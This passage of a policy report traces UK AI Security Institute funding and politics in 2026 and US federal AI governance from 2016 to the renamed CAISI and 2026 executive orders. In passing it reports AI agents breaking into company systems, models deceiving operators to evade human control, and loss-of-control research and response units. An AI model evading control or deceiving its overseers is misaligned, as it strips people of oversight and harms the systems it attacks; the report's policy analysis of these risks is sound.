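| April 2023 | £100 million | Not stated | Model infrastructure and public-service procurement |
| November 2023 | Same level as 2024–25 | Each year to 2030, if still needed | The AI Safety Institute |
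| Before September 2026 | £66 million | Each financial year | AISI |
| October 2026 | Additional £120 million | Not stated | AISI's testing, research and technical standards |

Ministers first announced the £100 million, often treated as AISI's starting budget, for a different purpose. It had no stated period and was also meant to cover infrastructure and procurement, so comparing it with the £66 million would give a misleading impression of a cut.

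AISI's newest funding is an "additional £120 million investment", which HM Treasury announced on 24 October 2026 in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The chancellor, John Healey, included it in the Budget four days later (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). The sum is therefore firm, but the Treasury did not say how many years it covers.

That omission matters because the possible budgets differ widely. If AISI gets the £120 million over three years on top of its existing funding, its annual budget rises from £66 million to £106 million. If it gets everything in one year, that year's budget is £186 million.

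AISI's £120 million is about a quarter of the package. Koopman also listed £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for AI-based cyber defence and £24 million for the cyber security of public services. Another £40 million is for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The total is £479 million, close to the £500 million figure that the Prime Minister's Office later gave for testing and defence.

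The same office said the £500 million came on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. Most of that earlier sum may be AISI's, since three years of its funding at £66 million a year would come to £198 million. But the office did not break the figure down, so the match could be a coincidence.

Healey's package also moved some catastrophic-risk work outside AISI. AISI tests models and studies how people might lose control of them, while the new agentic unit is supposed to act after a system has escaped its limits. The biosecurity programme will have its own laboratory, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Treasury. Those credits don't go to AISI, but they make the government more dependent on companies whose models AISI has to judge.

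### The letter and the Cabinet committee

Political interest in AISI rose quickly in autumn 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing had put pressure on governments to regulate. On 12 October the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government. Officials were also planning how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

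On 29 November AISI's directors put the case to Burnham in a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They saw evidence that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models, but said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement. AISI had also found that by February the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months, down from eight (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

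The directors were blunter about safeguards, writing that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times. This is a judgement about what scientists know how to do, so more testing or more money for AISI would not settle it by itself.

Andy Burnham said that AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", one of the strongest phrases in the coverage. The Straits Times attributed it to the directors' letter, but the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by the MP Byrne (2026), shows Burnham saying it between two quotations from the letter. The directors' own sentence about self-improvement, as Burnham read it out, was more cautious.

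The next day, Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He set out four principles for an international agreement: people must be able to control AI, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good. He suggested that these experts might work inside the AI companies. He credited Sunak with setting up AISI and called it a "global asset".

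Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office says its purpose is "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". This brings adoption and safety together at the top of government, as in the taskforce of April 2023. Burnham did not return the adoption work to AISI, but gave it the new task of publishing details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. He also offered its expertise to other countries.

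### Whether a body without legal powers is enough

Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. He did not require them to accept it, and AISI has no power to require it. Taylor (2026) had asked in October, in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

People often confuse two proposals in this debate. The first would put AISI on a statutory footing to protect it from ministers. The second would place legal duties on developers, giving AISI, or a regulator working with it, the right to see models and information. Parliament could pass either without the other, so AISI might gain a secure statutory footing and still rely on developers to grant access to their models voluntarily.

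After the 2024 election, the Labour government said it would seek laws for developers of the most powerful models. In November 2024, Kyle said the legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Ministers had not brought the bill to Parliament by December 2026. CDEI was also meant to get its own statute, but DSIT absorbed it before one was passed.

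AISI is in a stronger position than CDEI was. Three prime ministers have kept it, two of them from a different party than its founder. But its survival still depends on ministers finding it useful, and no law would protect it if it published an unwelcome finding about a company the government wanted to attract.

The case for leaving access voluntary is practical. AISI already tests leading models before release and says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to how companies develop them. Engineers who see AISI as a partner may show its staff things that a legal request would not cover. Most of the largest developers are American, so a British law could also cause disputes over jurisdiction or lead companies to delay their British launches.

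Voluntary access works best with companies that want to cooperate, but other companies matter too. In the Liaison Committee, Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's work on its use of AI, and asked whether the companies would really follow Burnham's principles. Burnham replied that some people in the companies were worried and had said that intervention was needed. That is evidence of goodwill at the time, but it leaves open what AISI could do if a company refused.

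Narayan's position lies somewhere in between. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said on 12 October, and he told companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. The Cabinet Office said ministers would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss of control and the reporting of near misses. The Prime Minister's Office describes the bill as setting rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and for data centres and IT providers. Unless ministers change it considerably, a hospital or power company could have new duties over AI while a developer would still be free to withhold a model from AISI.

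The directors' letter strengthens the argument for some powers more than others. Parliament could require developers to give AISI access and report incidents before anyone agrees on how to make a powerful system safe. A law that allowed release only after a developer proved its safeguards adequate would be much harder to apply because, according to the directors, reliable evidence of adequacy does not exist for substantially more capable systems. Such a law would either block those systems or let them through on weak evidence.

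### What AISI inherited, dropped and added

AISI inherited most of its work from the Frontier AI Taskforce and very little from the ethics bodies. Some of the work it appeared to drop continued under other names. For example, the Sovereign AI Fund now invests in British AI companies, which is close to one of the aims set in April 2023, and the October 2026 package gave the fund another £60 million.

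| | Work or feature | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Evaluation of frontier models for cyber and biological risks | From the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Inherited | Hogarth as chair, the research team and close links to Downing Street | From the taskforce |
| Inherited | Assessment of long-term AI risk | From the Office for AI, shared with a DSIT risk team |
| Dropped | AI pilots and procurement for public services | Stayed with DSIT in November 2023 |
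| Dropped | National AI capability | Stayed with DSIT, now partly the Sovereign AI Fund's work |
| Dropped | Bias as a focus of testing | Excluded in February 2025, with no direct replacement named |
| Added | Research on alignment, control and societal resilience | Grew under the institute and survived the renaming |
| Added | Criminal misuse team | Set up with the Home Office in 2025 |
| Added | Proposed international standards | Assigned in November 2026 |
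| Never acquired | Statutory footing or power to compel developers | Promised in 2024, not in place by December 2026 |

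## US federal AI work before the AI Safety Institute, 2016 to 2023

The US government also started with adoption. From 2019, some officials wanted the country to lead in AI, others were concerned about civil rights, and a commission was worried about China. None of them set up a team to test the most capable models, but they left a law, a guide to managing AI risks and a set of duties for NIST, the standards agency that later hosted the US AI Safety Institute.

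### Leadership and adoption

In February 2019 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Trump told research agencies to make AI a priority in their budgets, but the order provided no new money. He also told them to open more federal data to researchers and favour AI in fellowship and training programmes. He gave the White House budget office 180 days to write a memo on regulating AI, including ways to "reduce barriers to the use of AI technologies".

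Trump argued for protecting civil liberties and privacy for reasons similar to those behind Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). Protecting them would build public trust, which would help the country "fully realize the potential of AI technologies". The order's security concerns were attacks on AI systems and rivals getting hold of American technology. It doesn't mention the possibility that AI itself could cause mass harm.

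Trump also told NIST to plan the government's work on technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. His second order, in December 2020, set principles for federal agencies' use of AI. NIST later drew on those principles for its risk framework, according to its *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*.

Congress then put much of this work into law. On 1 January 2021, it overrode a presidential veto to pass the annual defence bill, which included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) lists the Act's purposes, which include American leadership in AI research, the use of trustworthy AI and preparing workers for AI.

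The Act created a National AI Initiative Office inside the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Its job was to support the government's AI committees, act as a contact point for industry and universities, and consult outside groups, including civil rights organisations. Congress required "sufficient staff", some on loan from other agencies, but gave no number. The office had no power over companies and no testing role.

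Congress had given this office a basis in statute, which British ministers had promised CDEI but never delivered. A president could understaff the office but could not repeal its duties. That protection is temporary because the whole initiative ends ten years after the Act became law.

The Act also set up a National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) to advise on, among other subjects, the state of AI science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". Congress treated AGI as a scientific milestone to follow, whereas the British government, in a sentence published several months later, treated it as a possible danger. The Act was more specific about present harms, requiring a subcommittee on law enforcement to examine bias and police use of facial recognition.

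NAIAC kept this interest in social effects after governments turned to frontier models. Its *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024) argued that safety standards needed both technical tests and studies of "the broader social systems in which the technology is used".

### The commission on national security

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence law. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members also included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The news site Transformer later described the commission as "stacked with industry insiders" in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Some members' companies sold the services that the government would be buying, which is a reason to treat the commission's spending proposals with caution.

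NSCAI was well staffed for a temporary body. Its *Staff List* has 44 names, not counting interns and outside contributors, which is more than CDEI's successor had in March 2024. Bajraktari writes in *Letter from the Executive Director* that federal agencies lent some of the staff, including military personnel.

The commission published its final report in March 2021. It recommended spending $40 billion to expand AI research and development, which it called a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. It also recommended a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on semiconductors.

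The commission thought the main danger was adopting AI too slowly. According to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), delaying adoption would "push all of the risk onto the next generation", because Americans would be left with old tools against modern adversaries. The draft also discussed serious harms that AI could cause. The commission thought that reckless use by "rogue states, criminals, or terrorists" was becoming more likely, and that badly designed autonomous weapons could increase the risk of military escalation.

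Misuse by terrorists fits both the security and catastrophic-risk framings. But in these passages the members described harm from hostile people or from a military system that fails, not from a general-purpose model that escapes its developers' control.

The commission also had a different idea of testing from today's frontier institutes. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* asked NIST to provide standards, performance metrics and tools to help people judge whether an AI system works as intended. An army buying software to recognise tanks, for example, needs to know how often the software mistakes a lorry for a tank, and whether it gets worse in snow. A model that works exactly as designed may still be dangerous in the wrong hands, and frontier evaluations have to address this danger because a reliability test wouldn't reveal it.

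NSCAI's *Preface* notes that Congress had already adopted several of the commission's recommendations in the defence bill that also contained the AI Initiative Act.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP, the White House science office, also worked on civil rights. It announced plans for an AI bill of rights in October 2021 and released the document a year later, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022). Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) presented it in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* as a guide to designing and using automated systems in ways that protect the public's rights. All three worked at OSTP, so the same office was responsible for promoting AI and for proposing limits on its use.

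OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) has five principles:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- They should protect people's data.
- People should know when a system is in use and get an explanation of its decisions.
- People should be able to turn to a human instead.

In the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, OSTP gave examples from patient care, hiring and credit, where systems had reproduced old inequalities or introduced new bias. None of its five principles is about weapons or loss of control. The Blueprint was non-binding (Global Data Review, *White House releases blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022).

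Even so, the section on safe systems contains two ideas that later became important for frontier models. OSTP wanted developers to test systems before deployment, and it wanted the possible outcomes to include "not deploying the system or removing a system from use" (*Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, 2022, Digital Policy Alert's copy). It had in mind tests of a product in its setting, such as software that helps a hospital decide which patients to treat first. The US government was therefore already advising that a bad result might stop a release a year before Britain founded its AI Safety Institute.

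### NIST's risk framework

In the 2020 Act, Congress gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST had already written voluntary frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy. Under 15 U.S.C. § 278h–1, the AI framework must set common definitions for properties such as safety, robustness, fairness and explainability, and NIST may not prescribe particular products. The section also requires NIST to support standards for testing AI training data and applications for bias.

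Congress authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in the 2021 financial year, rising by about 10% a year to $93.7 million in 2025. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, still described the agency's resources as "limited" in October 2023 testimony to Congress, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (Tabassi, 2023).

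After three workshops and public comments on two drafts, the agency published NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- Validity and reliability: it does the job it is meant to do, and keeps doing it.
- Safety: it doesn't put people, property or the environment in danger.
- Security and resilience: it can resist attacks and cope with unexpected events.
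- Accountability and transparency: people can get information about it, and someone answers for its results.
- Explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it reached a decision and what the decision means.
- Privacy: it protects people's data and their control over it.
- Fairness: the organisation looks for harmful bias and deals with it.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, because a system that gets its answers wrong can't be trustworthy, however open it is or however well it protects privacy. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, stronger privacy protection may make a model less accurate when there is little data.

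The framework organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a lender wants to buy a model that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. The figures below are invented.

Under **Govern**, the lender makes one executive responsible for the model and decides how much risk to accept. For fairness, it decides that approval rates for creditworthy people in different ethnic groups should be within three percentage points of each other. The lender sets this limit itself because NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

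Under **Map**, staff write down what the model is for, whom it will affect and which laws apply. They learn that the seller trained it on loans from a ten-year period when few people from one ethnic group got credit, so they mark unfairness as a serious risk.

**Measure.** The lender runs the model on old cases in which borrowers repaid. It approves 900 of 1,000 people in the larger group and 810 of 1,000 in the smaller one. The gap is nine points, three times the limit. The true gap could be wider, because people the lender refused in the past never had a chance to repay and so don't appear in the test. Staff also check the model's accuracy and security, and whether they can explain a refusal to a customer.

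**Manage.** The lender can reject the model, restrict its use or try to fix it. It asks the seller to retrain the model. The gap falls to two points, but the share of approved borrowers who default rises from 4% to 4.3%. The lender has to decide whether this is acceptable and record its reasons. If it goes ahead, it monitors the results, hears appeals and gives someone the authority to switch the model off.

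The framework helps the lender find the problem and assign someone to deal with it, but NIST leaves the lender to choose between fairness and losses. Another lender could follow every step and still accept a gap of eight points. The framework is also voluntary, although a House bill, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, would require federal agencies to use it.

In a passage on setting priorities, NIST also advised that if "catastrophic risks are present", or if severe harms are already happening, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks. Trump's 2019 order contains no advice this strong, and the Blueprint asked only that stopping be a possible outcome.

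NIST's advice did not define a catastrophic risk or describe a test for one. A lender can check for bias by comparing approvals in two groups, but in January 2023 the developer of a frontier model had no similar official method for testing whether the model would really help someone make a weapon. The developer would also decide for itself whether the risk was bad enough to stop.

### What existed in October 2023

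Tabassi testified on 18 October 2023, about two weeks before the government announced the US AI Safety Institute. NIST already had most of what the new institute could build on.

| What existed | Where | Use to a frontier unit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, with a Playbook of suggested actions | NIST | Shared terms and a process, but no tests for dangerous abilities |
| Generative AI working group, about 1,000 participants | Volunteers led by NIST staff | Guidelines in progress on testing before deployment, the origin of digital content, incident disclosure and governance |
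| Dioptra, a public testbed | NIST | Software for testing attacks on AI models |
| Guidance on bias, explainability and privacy | NIST | Methods for examining systems in use |
| Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center | NIST | An online collection of documents and measurement methods |
| National AI Initiative Office | OSTP | Coordination between agencies |
| NAIAC | Members appointed by the commerce secretary | Outside advice |
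| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | OSTP | Principles for testing and withdrawing systems |
| NSCAI's final report | Commission closed in 2021 | Recommendations, but no remaining staff |

NIST also had long experience measuring technology, having evaluated fingerprint systems since the 1960s and later face recognition. Its AI security tools, however, covered only part of what a frontier unit would need. Researchers could use one of them, Dioptra, to test whether an attacker could fool a model, for example by slightly altering an image. A frontier unit would also need to test whether an attacker could use a model to break into other systems.

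Tabassi told Congress that NIST's team included some of the world's top AI and standards experts, but did not say how large the team was. The agency had made bias "a premier area of focus". In October 2023, its strengths therefore matched CDEI's work more closely than the British taskforce's.

Congress had written NIST's older work into law, so adding frontier testing to the agency could not by itself end that work. In March 2026 NIST still listed the 2020 Act among its mandates, including the duty to support standards for testing AI for bias.

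## The US AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

On 30 October 2023, twelve days after Tabassi's testimony, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that covered both frontier models and civil rights. Two days later the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The order lasted less than 15 months. The institute still exists almost two years after the order ended, now under its third name.

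### The October 2023 order

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence, to make AI companies report to the government. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological data such as gene sequences. They had to describe their training plans and how they protected the model's files from theft, and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous.

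The general US reporting threshold, 10²⁶ operations, was ten times the EU's. By the 6 × N × D rule, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that such a model belongs in its stricter class, but the US threshold would not have required its developer to report it. No publicly known model had passed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, so Biden was targeting the next generation of models.

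This duty was compulsory, unlike the testing agreements that followed, but it only required companies to share information. A company had to report poor red-teaming results to the government but could still release the model.

Biden's order also defined the models that worried the administration as those that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The commission on national security had written about hostile people and failing military systems. Concern about a model deceiving its operators was new for a presidential order, and it belongs to the catastrophic-risk framing.

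Biden's executive order kept the older concerns. In the passage on civil rights, which the Oregon Legislature has copied, Biden wrote that irresponsible use of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". He promised to build on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists privacy, discrimination and disruption to jobs alongside safety, American competitiveness and the use of AI in government.

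NIST's tasks were just as varied. It had to write guidelines for red-teaming and find ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also had to adapt its risk framework to generative AI. The version it published in July 2024 covers risks ranging from access to information about chemical and biological weapons to harmful bias.

### A small institute with outside help

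The order did not mention an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department created one under its own authority, so neither a statute nor a presidential order established it.

Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, became director in February 2024. Tabassi became chief technology officer. EA Crux Project puts the initial budget, in March 2024, at $10 million, about a tenth of what Congress had authorised for all of NIST's AI work in 2025.

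The institute relied on a consortium to make up for its small size. The consortium began in February 2024 with more than 200 members from universities, advocacy groups, companies and government, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, and had over 280 by the end of the year. Members helped write guidelines and develop tests, providing expertise that the institute could not have bought with $10 million, though some of them also sold the systems the guidelines covered.

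In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the choice of Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings and had founded a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities. The staff feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction, would damage the agency's objectivity. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him the next month.

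VentureBeat relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how many people objected. But their complaint shows how much NIST's work differed from Christiano's. NIST had built its reputation on measuring things that already existed, while Christiano mainly studied what future systems might do.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Within about a year of its founding, the institute had worked with its British counterpart to test a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

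### 2025: "safety" leaves the name

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, ending the reporting duty. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order directing agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever hindered American dominance in AI. The institute survived because Biden's order had not created it, but it lost most of its written tasks.

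Kelly left in February. That month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 people, mostly recent hires on probation. The institute was very vulnerable to such a cut because it was only 15 months old. But it also signed a research agreement with Scale AI that month, which produced the DualChem benchmark 20 months later, as FedScoop reported.

In March Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new partnership agreement. The old one had asked for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The new one dropped all three phrases and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". Officials removed the vocabulary of safety as well as ethics, so the change was not simply a case of catastrophic risk pushing ethics aside.

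In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". NIST's page for the centre still lists the six duties in its new mandate. The 2023 column below combines the Commerce Department's founding announcement with the goals the institute set itself in 2024.

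| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate advanced models for emerging risks and "known impacts" | Lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security |
| Risks to examine | Safety broadly, including misuse and effects on society | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Guidelines | Standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines on security, and help with industry's voluntary standards |
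| AI-generated content | Standards for proving where content came from | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not listed | Assess adversaries' models for capabilities, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
| Industry | One group among many in the consortium | CAISI is its "primary point of contact" in government |
| Other countries | Share research with other safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad |
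| Power over developers | None | None |

Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks continued. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more oversight of AI, welcomed this. Its president, Brad Carson, said the focus on security and evaluation showed an understanding that innovation and security "must go hand in hand". He asked lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority.

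The largest additions to the mandate concerned competition between countries. It now includes comparing American models with Chinese ones and defending American companies against foreign rules, neither of which was among the institute's tasks in 2023.

The most important omission from the 2025 mandate is loss of control, which Biden's order had named. The word "demonstrable" in the mandate also seems to discourage work on dangers nobody has yet observed. By the summer of 2026, however, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, so officials could count at least some loss-of-control tests as covering a demonstrable risk without changing the mandate.

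### What happened to bias

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework. It did not list fairness or harmful bias for removal, and NIST was still required by law to support standards for testing AI for bias.

But the administration used the word "bias" in a different sense. In the same month, Trump signed an order to stop federal agencies from using models with what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "ideological biases or social agendas". Biden's officials had used "biased" to describe a model that turned down qualified applicants from a minority group, while Trump's meant one with political opinions built into its answers. An agency could test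 for both, but a model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

The Action Plan also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". These evaluations cover what a chatbot tells ordinary users, which is closer to the old work on misinformation than to weapons testing, but the administration limited them to Chinese models.

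### Mythos and two short directorships

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. The government was divided over Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, but DIGITIMES reported that US security agencies had adopted its new model, Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

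Burns lasted four days. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns when it learned about Burns's earlier job at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) instead wrote in *SCOOP*, a report for the Daily Signal, that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. The department replaced Burns, a frontier AI researcher, with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

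CAISI kept making agreements with developers during these changes. In May it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. The AI Safety Institute had begun making such agreements with two companies in 2024, so at least five had now signed them. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

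The government's relations with Anthropic stayed erratic. The Commerce Department put export controls on the company's new models because of their offensive cyber abilities, then lifted them about two weeks later. Mitchell reported that, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic benefited from that verdict, so its account is not independent evidence. If the tests helped to end the controls, the centre had more influence than its mandate suggests, because a voluntary test would have affected whether a company could sell abroad.

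Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary. But Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote a letter citing press reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

### Executive Order 14409

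On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the most important American document on frontier testing since Biden's order. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing of a nearly identical order in late May, then postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) noted that the signed order asked companies for 30 days of access to new models, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

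Most of the order is about defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against AI-assisted hacking. One part sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The part on frontier models, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
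2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask about a model that is still in development.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses early.

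The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. The 90-day draft would have allowed access from early July.

Everything in the section is voluntary for companies, including the official tests Trump ordered. He wrote that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Biden had required companies to report but had set no tests they had to pass.

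The thresholds are also very different. Biden's reporting rule used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which anyone with the training figures could check. Only the government can tell whether a model meets the threshold in Trump's 2026 order, because the tests and the pass mark are secret. But the newer threshold measures the danger more directly. Trump's order could cover a small model that is very good at hacking, which Biden's rule would have missed, and would not cover a huge model that is poor at hacking. The 2026 threshold covers only cyber capability, so the ability to help design a pathogen would not qualify a model.

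The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also points out that the criteria for becoming a trusted partner are not public, although partners get early access to the most advanced models. It suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments and having NIST publish the criteria.

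There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because developers can train a model on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and its score then means little. Max Fenkell of Scale AI made this point to FedScoop when discussing the government's need for its own tests. But the research centres already have secure facilities and staff, so they could check the NSA's work without anyone publishing the questions.

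The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. A year after the department made CAISI industry's main contact for testing, the president gave an intelligence agency the leading role in cyber testing.

### The reports that stopped

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had restricted CAISI. Officials had told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

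Members of both parties complained. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked on 26 June that CAISI be able to publish as much as possible. He also supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two bodies to work together (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The argument for openness was partly commercial: researchers and businesses learn from published tests, and CAISI's evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped them avoid unsafe models.

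Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to complain that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer contained findings on propaganda and censorship. The Action Plan required CAISI to do this research and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and requested answers by 1 September.

The halt was only partial. The Associated Press overstated it in November when it wrote, in the report that ABC News carried, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". After the reported order to stop, NIST posted CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In July it published a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of the cyber abilities of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Under its newest name the centre has also issued draft guidance on measuring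 uplift and on preparing for incidents during training and testing, according to NIST's list of news.

All of these publications concern either methods or Chinese models. The administration therefore most likely stopped reports on leading American models and limited those on Chinese models to capabilities and security. Secrecy has an obvious purpose when a report would describe how well a model breaks into computers, but it is harder to justify for tests of propaganda, because publishing those results gives an attacker nothing to use.

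The White House also did not publish its August testing framework, so outsiders cannot check what companies have agreed to. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an official said the government had met the order's deadline for the framework. CAISI, which the order does not mention, has some part in the framework, according to *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026).

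### The September order and accord

On 29 September Trump hosted almost two dozen technology executives at the White House. The meeting produced two documents, only one of which was about safety.

The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) changed the government's term for AI to "super intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the order attached the term to the existing legal definition of AI, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). By 30 September, the new term therefore covered even spam filters that met that definition. Agencies had no deadline for adopting it and did not have to alter old documents. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department's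 instructions extended the wording to emails, speeches and job titles but left legal language alone.

Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition of AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The definition could matter more than the name, because several of NIST's duties depend on the statutory meaning of AI. A narrower definition, which only Congress can enact, could shrink those duties.

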